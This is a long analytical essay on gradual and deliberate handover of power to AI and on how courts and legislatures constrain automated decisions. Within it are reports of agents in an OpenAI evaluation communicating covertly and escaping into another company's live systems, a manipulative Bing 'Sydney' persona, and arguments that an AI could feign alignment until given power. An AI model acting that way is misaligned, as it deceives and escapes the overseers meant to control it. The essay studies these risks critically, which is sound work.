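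The cultural part of the argument is more speculative. Harmful ideas have always had a natural limit, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would disappear if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Unrelated models now adopt Sydney's manner after a few lines of prompting.

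The state matters most for democracy. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. Even autocracies needed educated workers, which helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations later. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to anyone else. It could still hold elections, but voters would have little bargaining power between elections.

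Nearly all of this evidence is about the past, so it shows that institutions have depended on people but cannot show what happens when that dependence ends. Kulveit and colleagues also include a simplified model of automation in which wages rise for a while, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. The model illustrates the worry but does not test it. The argument also assumes that AI will outperform people across nearly all mental work and that governments will not redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

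Dependence also probably explains less than the argument requires. Democracies pay pensions to people who have stopped working, and Norway remained a democracy after oil made its government rich. Voting, law and sympathy evidently have some influence of their own. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners and Norwegians live in societies that still run on human work. That is true, but nobody knows how much influence a vote would have in a society that didn't.

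*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose power. This assumption needs more defence than it usually gets, because people who are losing their livelihoods can vote for bans and block data centres, and firms whose customers have no wages will struggle to pay for more research. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that the companies would use their wealth to weaken such resistance.

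Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, argues that each delegation to an AI agent can be rational while together they leave humans with formal authority but without effective control. His example is an OpenAI security evaluation in which around 1,200 agents found ways to communicate through shared infrastructure and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Agents eventually left their test environment and entered the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. This is good evidence that a group of agents can do things that tests of a single model would miss, but it is weak evidence of how a democracy loses power. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, addresses that question more closely by looking at organisations. McKee argues that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time", rather than AI taking it, because they are arranged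 so that nobody is in a position to refuse.

### The case for a deliberate handover

Some people in the AI industry expect humans to lose control whatever they do, so they would rather choose their ruler than end up with one by accident. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting an employee of a large AI company who thought that once superintelligence exists, the only option is rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. This was not the outcome he preferred, but he was more afraid that everyone would die.

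The simplest positive case for delegation concerns cars. Mills (2026) writes in *Scoop*, an Axios report on opinion among AI companies, that proponents think people should drive far less or stop once statistics show automated cars to be safer than human drivers. Someone who insists on driving then endangers other people for the sake of a preference. The same reasoning covers any decision on which lives depend. If an AI could prevent disasters better than any official, a government that kept the official in charge would be choosing extra deaths and would owe the victims an explanation. This goes further than Raz's argument that people may do better by obeying a good authority, because it implies that keeping control wrongs others.

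Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the industry, defends handing over much more in his essay "Against Against Handover". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five visions of AI rule that appear to be Alexander's: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Alexander seems to favour the last. In the passage that Teslo quotes, he supposes that people have built a godlike AI and are satisfied that it is fully aligned. He would let it choose its own direction and humanity's, and asks why people shouldn't tell it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

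The case for letting a superintelligent AI make society's decisions without restrictions is hard to resist if one supposes that it understands what is good for people better than they do and cares about nothing else. Restrictions could only make such an AI do worse, since each would either forbid something it was never going to do or prevent it from helping.

The most detailed plan, the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, requires much less trust. The nonprofit's earlier *AI 2027* predicted that a race to superintelligence would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group's members regard the new scenario as a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Alexander helped write the scenario and explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he stresses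 that the opinions are his own.

In the scenario, the United States and China agree to find the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The planners expect to find about 98.5 per cent of them. The two governments then raise the permitted capability of AI together, stopping in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the most brilliant people. For roughly ten years, those systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Around 2040, when people are "very certain" that the AIs are fully aligned, people hand them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government and keep the policy layer. A president would still make the day-to-day decisions, but if he attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

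Alexander takes this step because aligned AI would leave human beings as the main danger. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. One of the governments might have hidden the missing 1.5 per cent of chips and be using them to train a weapon. An AI guard that nobody could bribe, frighten or deceive looks safer than trusting every future leader of every nuclear state.

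Advocates can add that democracy in its current form may not be an option. The AI Futures Project does not expect people to keep effective control if the race continues. It expects that even if a company did align its systems, a tiny group, perhaps one person, would command "the world's only army of superintelligences" for some months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reluctantly reaches a similar view. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the proposed alternatives either involve something worse than a handover or would soon collapse. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence.

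### What the company leaders said in autumn 2026

In September Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the United Nations Security Council that increasingly autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticized the industry in an October lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball described a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said that the people who hold this view don't all think the change is good, but they feel it is inevitable. He developed the point in his essay "The Silent Consensus" on OpenAI's website.

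Ball also argued against inevitability by noting that anyone who held this view five or ten years ago, and heard what AI can do today, would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is evidence against a quick collapse, but weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues, whose model has wages rising before they fall. A healthy labour market fits both their account and Ball's, and a lasting drop in labour's share of national income would better distinguish the two. Ball admitted that he might be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go.

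In November, Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and at the DealBook Summit, a *New York Times* conference, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Wang was reacting to a mathematical breakthrough at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

On 25 November Mills, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, reported that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" described, as one possible future,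 an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward. A company slide from several years earlier described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, and he compared AI rule to autocracy, which greater speed would not justify. In his view, the Axios report had confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software.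 He accused unnamed rivals of talking about "human control and agency" without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report.

Most of the remarks that Mills collected do concern tasks, and Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. The passage about distributing resources is harder to explain as a task, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Still, the passage describes an imagined arrangement, which is different from recommending one.

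Castro points out that Amodei's stated position is close to Altman's. Amodei used this similarity in his reply, saying that all the AI companies are automating increasingly complex work while acknowledging the risks and adding safeguards. In his view, the disagreement that matters is about where people set the limits.

The denials did not convince everyone. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community favours a handover, but this is one observer's impression of a social circle and is at most evidence that the view is not rare. Mowshowitz, however, finds the denial consistent with everything he knows Amodei has said in public,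 and doubts that the slide ever had full corporate approval.

Mowshowitz's complaint is different and applies equally to OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks company leaders know a handover is deeply unpopular, have nothing better to offer, and talk vaguely about democracy, hoping somebody will work out the details. One of his examples is the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants aligned AIs to monitor the others and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak himself says this will fail on the current path. It would need a cap on the speed of progress, and he does not know how to impose one. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" remarked that opposing a handover in principle is easy, but that the organisations that give most of themselves to AI are the ones that succeed. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same competitive pressure. If it is as strong as roon thinks, a chief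 executive could sincerely reject a handover and still help to bring one about.

### Could people verify it, undo it or agree to it?

Alexander and the AI Futures Project both say that a handover should depend on knowing that the AI is aligned. Teslo wonders how anyone could establish this. *Introducing Plan A* gives a fairly careful answer for systems at the level of the best human minds. Under the plan, other AIs from rival companies and countries watch everything these systems do and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers read the systems' written reasoning and also deliberately build some misaligned systems, under strict control, to learn what such systems would try.

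These methods collect evidence about how an AI behaves while people have power over it, and the handover removes that power. An AI with aims of its own would have a strong reason to behave well until then, so years of good conduct in a guarded data centre would not prove that it would behave well afterwards. Alexander accepts that none of these precautions could contain a true superintelligence. He hopes that researchers will eventually build a different kind of AI whose alignment they can prove mathematically. Such a proof would be a great advance, but it would still depend on having the right definition of "aligned".

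Jack Despain Zhou, another blogger, doubts that there could be a satisfactory definition. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, argues that every person and every society is a coalition of competing wills. No single authority could be aligned with all of them, and a permanent settlement would create permanent losers who were right to reject it. This is a serious objection to asking a godlike AI to arrange the world, but a weaker one to an AI that only guards nuclear weapons, because people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree that nobody should launch a missile on a whim.

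The comparison with self-driving cars is weakest at this point. Cars make the same kinds of journey millions of times, everyone agrees that a crash is bad, and engineers can compare the crash rates of human and automated drivers. Nobody could collect such figures for governing a country, because there are too few countries to experiment on, there is no agreed measure of success, and some of the worst mistakes would happen only once. The comparison therefore supports delegating frequent decisions whose results are easy to score, but it gives hardly any support to transferring sovereignty to AI.

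The more modest plan faces a dilemma over whether people should be able to switch the missile AI off. The AI exists to overrule people, and if a president can switch it off, so can a president who is planning a coup. If nobody can, the handover is permanent, and people depend on the goodwill of a master they cannot dismiss, however kindly it treats them. One compromise would be an AI that stands down only on the joint order of several governments, or of a large majority of voters in many countries, much as some constitutions allow amendment only by special majorities. But an AI strong enough to stop a coup could probably also ignore a referendum, so this safeguard against a misaligned AI would work only if the AI were aligned enough to respect it.

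Gradual disempowerment is also hard to reverse because people may lack the skills to replace AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it does. A country that later wanted to bring back human administrators might have trained hardly any for twenty years.

Critics also object to the lack of consent. Zhou writes, "I do not consent", and Teslo cannot see at what point most of humanity would agree. *AI 2040* is more open to this objection than its careful safeguards suggest. In Alexander's summary, the United States and China make the agreement and bring in other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", although the arrangement would bind people everywhere. A world referendum would be an improvement, but it would still bind those who voted against the handover and everyone born later. Democracies also do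 this routinely, but the losers of an ordinary vote can hope to win the next one, whereas a permanent handover would remove that hope. Locke would have gone further and denied that any majority could grant such power.

Drift involves even less consent. Customers agree to each purchase and managers sign each contract, but nobody ever asks them about the total.

Advocates of handover can fairly answer that people did not consent to the present system either, in which a few leaders can start a nuclear war. This is a good argument for better control over nuclear weapons, but it justifies a handover only if advocates can show that less drastic controls, such as requiring several officials to approve a launch, could not remove most of the danger.

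### When tasks add up

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks works well for the examples he gives. A passenger in a driverless car still decides where to go, and a company that asks an AI to design a drug can test the drug. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the Axios report, writing that AI systems will of course hold some decision-making power, since the coding assistant he is using already has some.

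It works less well when AI takes over many tasks together. Suppose that AI agents take over the jobs in a city's benefits office one at a time. One forecasts the budget, and others score claims, answer appeals and write the annual report to the council. Each does its task from beginning to end, as Amodei describes, and the council still passes the budget. But everything the councillors know about the office now comes from the systems they are supposed to supervise. If the forecast makes generous payments look unaffordable, they will probably vote to cut them. The councillors' votes mostly ratify what the agents have prepared, though nobody decided that AI should govern welfare in the city. Dutch student-grants officers were in much the same position when they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal.

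Amodei recognises at least one task that can lead to a loss of control when AI does it, which is building successive generations of AI. He warns that with too little supervision, AI's abilities could grow faster than people can control or adapt to. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report to governments how much of this work they have automated. The same reasoning applies outside the laboratories to any set of tasks that includes producing the information people need to supervise the rest.

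McKee's definition of control is one way to examine the total. Under it, somebody must be able to notice when things have gone badly wrong, object to the decision, halt the system and undo its effects, and must also have something to lose by failing to act. McKee also asks for a way to stop the system that somebody has used or tested. In the benefits office, a councillor could ask who would notice if the forecasts were wrong, and whether that person relies on the same agents to check them. The city could also run the office without its agents for a week each year to find out whether the staff still know how to pay people.

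## What constitutions, courts and governments forbid and allow

Courts and legislatures have dealt for decades with small delegations to machines, such as a program that assigns teachers to schools or a credit score that determines who gets a loan, though no court has had to rule on a handover to superintelligent AI. Their decisions are better evidence of what democracies hold than anything company leaders said in autumn 2026, because they bind officials and somebody had to justify them in public. Statutes show what a majority of legislators could agree on, while judgments show what judges think an older text requires, sometimes against the government's wishes. Neither can show that the fear behind a rule is well founded, so law bears mainly on the descriptive claim about what democracies hold.

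The fear of delegating power to machines predates machine learning. France's data protection act of January 1978 opens by declaring that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy, or individual or public liberties. The original version barred judges from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred officials and companies from basing one solely on such a profile. The European Union adopted a similar rule for all its members in 1995 and replaced it in 2016 with the rule that now matters most in Europe.

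### Article 22 and the score that decides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract with the person, or one that the person has explicitly agreed to, but it must then provide someone who can intervene, hear the person's side and reconsider. A public body usually needs the third exception, which requires a national or EU law that authorises the automation and lays down suitable safeguards, so a manager's decision to buy a fraud-scoring system would not be enough.

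In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to get around the word "solely" by having somebody approve every result. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company. A lender had turned down an applicant who had a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how such scores work, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

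The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were worried about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the company that calculated it would otherwise have had no duty to explain it to the applicant. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects.

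The ruling protects the right to challenge a decision by making it depend on how people use a score, regardless of who signs the letter. The officers who pressed the button in the Dutch student-grants office would probably not have counted as making the decision. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a welfare fraud score. Caseworkers may draw strongly on the score, but it only triggers an investigation, and the court did not have to decide whether an investigation affects someone as significantly as the refusal of a loan.

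In February 2025 the same court ruled on what companies must reveal about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used the customer's data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

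### Rules that people write in advance

The GDPR leaves each country to decide what its public bodies may automate. In 2018 the French parliament voted to let the administration make individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the bill before the Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect. The senators argued that officials would be giving up their power to assess individual cases. They also argued that an algorithm able to revise its own rules would in effect be making regulations, a power the constitution gives mainly to the prime minister. They added that nobody could publish such rules in advance because nobody would know them.

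The Council upheld the provision. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) reasons that officials would only be applying rules and criteria that the responsible authority had fixed beforehand, within existing law, so the government had not abandoned its power. It then lists conditions for relying on an algorithm alone:

- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and officials must describe the algorithm's main features to the person on request. If they cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, they may not rely on it alone.
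- The person can appeal to the administration, which must then decide without relying only on the algorithm. A judge who hears a later appeal may demand details of how it works.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

The authority must also control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person in detail how the algorithm handled their case. The Council concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules cannot be the only basis for a decision unless the authority controls and validates it.

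This ruling comes closer to meeting the five conditions of control than any other here. It covers authorisation, limits, visibility and challenge, but does not address whether the administration could manage without the algorithm. An authority could still use machine learning if it trained a model, froze it and checked it before use, but a model that nobody can explain would not be allowed, however accurate it was. The main weakness is again the word "only", because an agency that adds a human step, even a hurried one, can argue that the ban on self-revising algorithms no longer applies.

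Finland set limits on automation according to the kind of decision. It has no constitutional court, so the Constitutional Law Committee, made up of members of parliament, checks bills against the constitution. In 2019 the committee examined a bill that would have let the immigration service automate decisions, and it called for general legislation on automated decisions. One of its concerns was that the Finnish constitution makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their actions, and it was not clear which official would answer for a decision made by a computer.

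The government produced a general bill in September 2022. Hirvonen (2023), a legal researcher, notes that the bill covered only fully automated decisions made by fixed rules, and that the committee gave its opinion on it in January 2023. Parliament approved the bill in February 2023. According to *Automated decision-making*, a page by the Finnish pension insurer Varma, an authority may now automate a decision only if the matter does not require individual consideration. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, cites the new provisions as the national authorisation that Article 22 requires. The main issue was the limits of the power. Officials may have a computer apply rules that people have written, but they may not leave the decision to a score produced by machine learning.

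Under the Finnish law, the patent and registration office (PRH) must also disclose its automated procedures, and it publishes the formal decisions that introduce them. But PRH points out that the law does not count a decision as automated when software only drafts it and an official handles the case. The legal limits on automation may also change, because Finland is preparing legislation to expand AI and automation in public digital services, according to *Our Comments on Finland's Plans to Expand the Use of AI*, a consultation response from the research project Trust-M.

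### Code that works like law

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, had to deal with a program that the education ministry used to match teachers to posts. The ministry used it in a national plan to recruit and place teachers, part of a 2015 school reform. Some teachers were sent to distant provinces while colleagues who ranked below them got the posts they had asked for, and the ministry could not explain why.

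Some Italian judges would have rejected such programs altogether. Nicotra and Varone (2019) quote doubts about whether the size and complexity of a procedure can justify handing it to a wholly impersonal mechanism that cannot assess individual cases. A lower court held that algorithms inherently cannot meet the standards of impartiality, effectiveness and transparency that bind public bodies. According to MediaLaws, a law journal, three Council of State rulings in 2019 superseded that approach.

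The Council of State welcomed automation for large, standardised procedures because it is quick and impartial, but treated the algorithm as a legal rule in mathematical form. Its April 2019 ruling, discussed in *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A* (Desantis, 2019), requires that people be able to find out what the rule is, who wrote it and how, and what priorities it contains. A judge must also be able to review the rule as fully as any other official act.

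The ministry lost again in December. The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) added that a person must be able to check, confirm or overrule the algorithm's result, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. The judges dismissed trade secrecy as an objection because, in their view, companies that supply software for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with it.

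These rulings address the unofficial lawmaking by system designers that Bovens and Zouridis described. They treat code as a rule that has to meet the standards for rules. A court in Naples applied the same idea in 2022 to an agency that had used an algorithm to recalculate subsidies for mountain farming and wanted to reclaim some of the money. Chambers reports that the court required the agency to make the algorithm knowable and comprehensible to the people it affected. The Italian parliament has since gone further with Law 132 of 2025, which gives AI only a supporting role in administrative decisions and makes a human being solely responsible for each decision. Iorio (2026) examines this law together with the case law under the name "algorithmic legality".

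Dutch judges made a similar demand on privacy grounds. Parliament had allowed the social affairs ministry to link files from municipalities, the tax authority and benefit agencies, and to run them through the fraud-detection system SyRI. The system flagged people for possible investigation, but the law did not require anyone to tell them, and the ministry wanted to keep the risk indicators secret. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled in February that the legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

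Article 8 allows a government to interfere with private life only as far as is necessary in a democratic society. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that a government may use new technology for it. But they found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance, partly because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The state had disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators, so the judges could not check its account of what kind of technology SyRI was. Bouter (2020), the blogger whose translation is quoted here, thought the victory was a sham in practice.

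SyRI was better authorised than most such systems, because an act of parliament governed it. It failed in court because its workings were not visible enough for people to challenge it. Nobody had to prove that SyRI had flagged a particular person wrongly. Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case, reports that the government did not appeal, and that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019. The ruling ended SyRI but not the wider practice, as Rotterdam kept its own fraud score until 2021.

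In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police run analysis software over linked databases to prevent crimes, because the laws set too low a threshold for its use. The court relied on a right to control information about oneself, which it derives partly from human dignity. It also warned that self-learning systems could move away from their original programming until officials could no longer follow them.

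### The American ban on delegating lawmaking

The American nondelegation doctrine is about delegation itself, unlike privacy rules, but it restricts Congress little in practice. The Constitution gives Congress all the legislative powers it grants, and the doctrine, which echoes Locke, holds that Congress may not pass those powers on. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to delegate as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for the delegate to follow. The Court struck down two statutes for lacking one in 1935 and has struck down none on that ground since.

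The doctrine is stricter when the delegate is private. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set hours and wages for their competitors as well. It called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because the delegates were not officials and their interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they would regulate. Later rulings let private bodies advise, as long as a public agency makes the final decision.

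*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) tested both branches. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to subsidise phone and internet services for poor households, rural areas and schools, among others, with money it collects from telecoms companies. The FCC has a private non-profit company estimate the subsidies' cost each quarter. Consumers' Research, a conservative campaign group, objected that Congress had given away its power to tax and that the FCC had then passed it to the private company.

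The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the statute sets real limits, because the FCC may collect only what is "sufficient" for the services Congress described. The company only advises, and FCC rules forbid it to make policy or interpret unclear provisions.

The same rules treat the company's estimates as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The majority did not think this made the arrangement unconstitutional, because the FCC could change the figures and was responsible for the result. So the doctrine depends on who has the authority to decide, and much less on whether they ever use it. American courts might well uphold a system in which a program proposed the charges and an agency adopted them by not responding. The European judges in the SCHUFA case applied a stricter test.

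Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, had already argued that government use of machine learning can satisfy both branches. Somebody must state a learning algorithm's objective in mathematical terms, such as minimising the number of claims an office pays by mistake, and this is more precise than many principles courts have accepted. A program also has no business interests, so the worry about self-interested coal producers does not arise. Officials still choose the objective and can stop using the program.

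This argument is persuasive as a prediction about American courts, especially after the 2025 ruling. It is a much weaker defence of self-government, because Congress does not write laws as formulas. Suppose a statute tells an agency to "prevent fraud", and a contractor turns this into a formula that treats missing one cheat as being as bad as investigating ten honest claimants. Even if the program has no interests, the company that sells it does, and that company has made a political choice. The formula's precision does not show that anyone elected agreed with that choice.

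### Secret formulas and due process

Individual Americans are more likely to rely on due process, the guarantee of a fair procedure before the government takes someone's life, liberty or property. Courts reached different outcomes in two well-known cases about formulas that private companies kept secret.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had been the driver in a shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, the commercial program that Lazar uses as an example of concentrated power. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis could not find out how the program had weighed the information about him because its maker treated this as a trade secret.

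The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in 2016, noting that he could check the answers that went into the score and that the judge had said the sentence would have been the same without it. The court required future reports to carry a written warning that the formula is secret and that studies suggest such scores may wrongly rate minority offenders as high risks. It also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

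Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added in a separate opinion that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. This distinction seems hard to enforce, since a judge who has read the words "high risk" may not know how much they influenced the decision. The Wisconsin court accepted one judge's description of his own reasoning, whereas the SCHUFA judges looked at what lenders did with poor scores in nearly all cases.

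Houston's public schools bought a program from the software company SAS that rated teachers by their pupils' test results, and used low ratings as a reason to dismiss teachers. Neither the teachers nor the school district could reproduce the ratings. Correcting a mistake in one teacher's rating meant running the whole analysis again, which might change everybody else's. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers take their due process claim to trial. He accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but wrote that if a public body's policy of relying on a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy.

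The district settled the case that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over such ratings while the ratings remained impossible to verify. The teachers got what they wanted, but without a final judgment the case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. They still fared better than Loomis did in challenging a hidden scoring method. One reason may be that the teachers could check almost nothing, while Loomis could at least check his answers. Another may be that judges are reluctant to reopen sentences.

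### Governments that want fewer limits

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but in June 2025 it replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act, an organisation may generally automate significant decisions about people entirely, and the old restrictions survive mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must tell people about such decisions, let them comment on and contest the result, and have a human intervene if they ask. In ordinary cases, a public body no longer needs a specific law authorising the automation.

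The Act treats a decision as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so a signature given without thought should not count. This improves on wording that refers only to "solely" automated decisions. But the Act also lets ministers, with parliament's approval, make regulations about what counts as meaningful, and a generous definition could allow unthinking sign-off to count again.

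The British reform is good evidence that democracies do not regard automated decisions as a threat in themselves. An elected parliament replaced a general prohibition with a general permission. It still required that decisions be visible and open to challenge, but dropped much of the requirement that they be specifically authorised. In the badly run city, the manager's purchase might now be lawful if claimants got a notice and a working appeal, even though the council had never voted on it.

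The European Commission proposed a move in the same direction in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the change would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could make the same decision.

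The EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, as the Court of Justice had clarified it, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. Several national governments took a similar view. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, an explanatory note from April 2026, presents a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions but accepts the looser test for contracts.

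The governments agreed on a negotiating position for the whole package on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported four days later that the European Parliament still had no position, that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and that none of the package was law. Article 22 therefore remains as it was. The looser contract test would matter to people who want loans or phone contracts, but it would hardly affect welfare claimants, who have no contract with the benefits office.

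### Decisions about force

An office can repay a benefit it stopped by mistake, whereas nobody can appeal against a missile strike or undo it. People therefore have to control an autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without further human action, before it attacks. They have to limit where and against what it may act, and be able to stop it in time. However, no treaty deals specifically with such weapons.

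Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision to develop rules does not show what most governments would accept.

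In the United States, a 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon itself decides what is appropriate.

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month, but the two sides described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement after the talks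 included that agreement.

Requiring that a human be involved in a decision is much weaker than requiring that a human control it. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target is involved, but McKee's test would also require that the officer be able to notice a mistake and stop the attack. An agreement without a text also leaves legislatures and courts with nothing to enforce. China is not a democracy, so its half of the exchange is not evidence of what democracies hold. The episode does suggest that few leaders want to reject "human control" publicly, at least while nobody has defined the phrase.

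Objections based on human dignity are more prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons than in the cases about scores and benefits. António Guterres, as UN secretary-general, called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant", and his objection did not depend on how often they hit the wrong person.

### What kind of wrong the law sees

Nearly all of these rules permit delegation on conditions. The bans are few and narrow, such as the French ban on relying solely on algorithms that revise their own rules unchecked, or Finland's ban on letting machine-learning systems decide. When judges ruled against SyRI and the Italian teacher postings, they objected to how the governments had arranged the delegation, and either government could have tried again with a more open system. Democracies seem to find unconditional delegation unacceptable, but they do not treat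 the use of machines as a threat in itself. The British reform shows that they disagree about which conditions are worth imposing.

They also disagree about what is wrong with uncontrolled delegation. The Hague court relied on privacy, the American teachers on due process, and the Italian judges on transparency and the duty to give reasons. The French senators appealed to the guarantee of rights and the proper place of regulatory power. Only the nondelegation doctrine is mainly about collective self-government, and it is among the easiest of these tests to pass. None of the rulings rests on freedom from domination, though France's 1978 act mentions liberties.

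That silence doesn't prove much, because lawyers have to plead rights that a legal text contains rather than a theory of freedom. A better clue is whether people have to show that a decision was wrong in order to win. The opponents of SyRI did not, and the French rule forbids relying solely on a secret algorithm even if it never makes a mistake. Such rules are easier to explain if unchecked power is objectionable in itself than if only bad decisions matter, although a legislator might demand openness simply to prevent errors. Privacy could also explain the SyRI ruling, because linking someone's files is already an interference. *Loomis* is closer to the idea of freedom as non-interference, since it counted against Loomis that the score had apparently made no difference to his sentence.

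The law is weakest on revocation. A government could comply with every one of these rulings and still depend completely on its supplier, because none of the judges had to consider whether the agency could still do the work itself, and the statutes do not address that question either. A claimant can challenge a score in court, but hardly anyone could sue a city for no longer employing people who know how to manage without the software.

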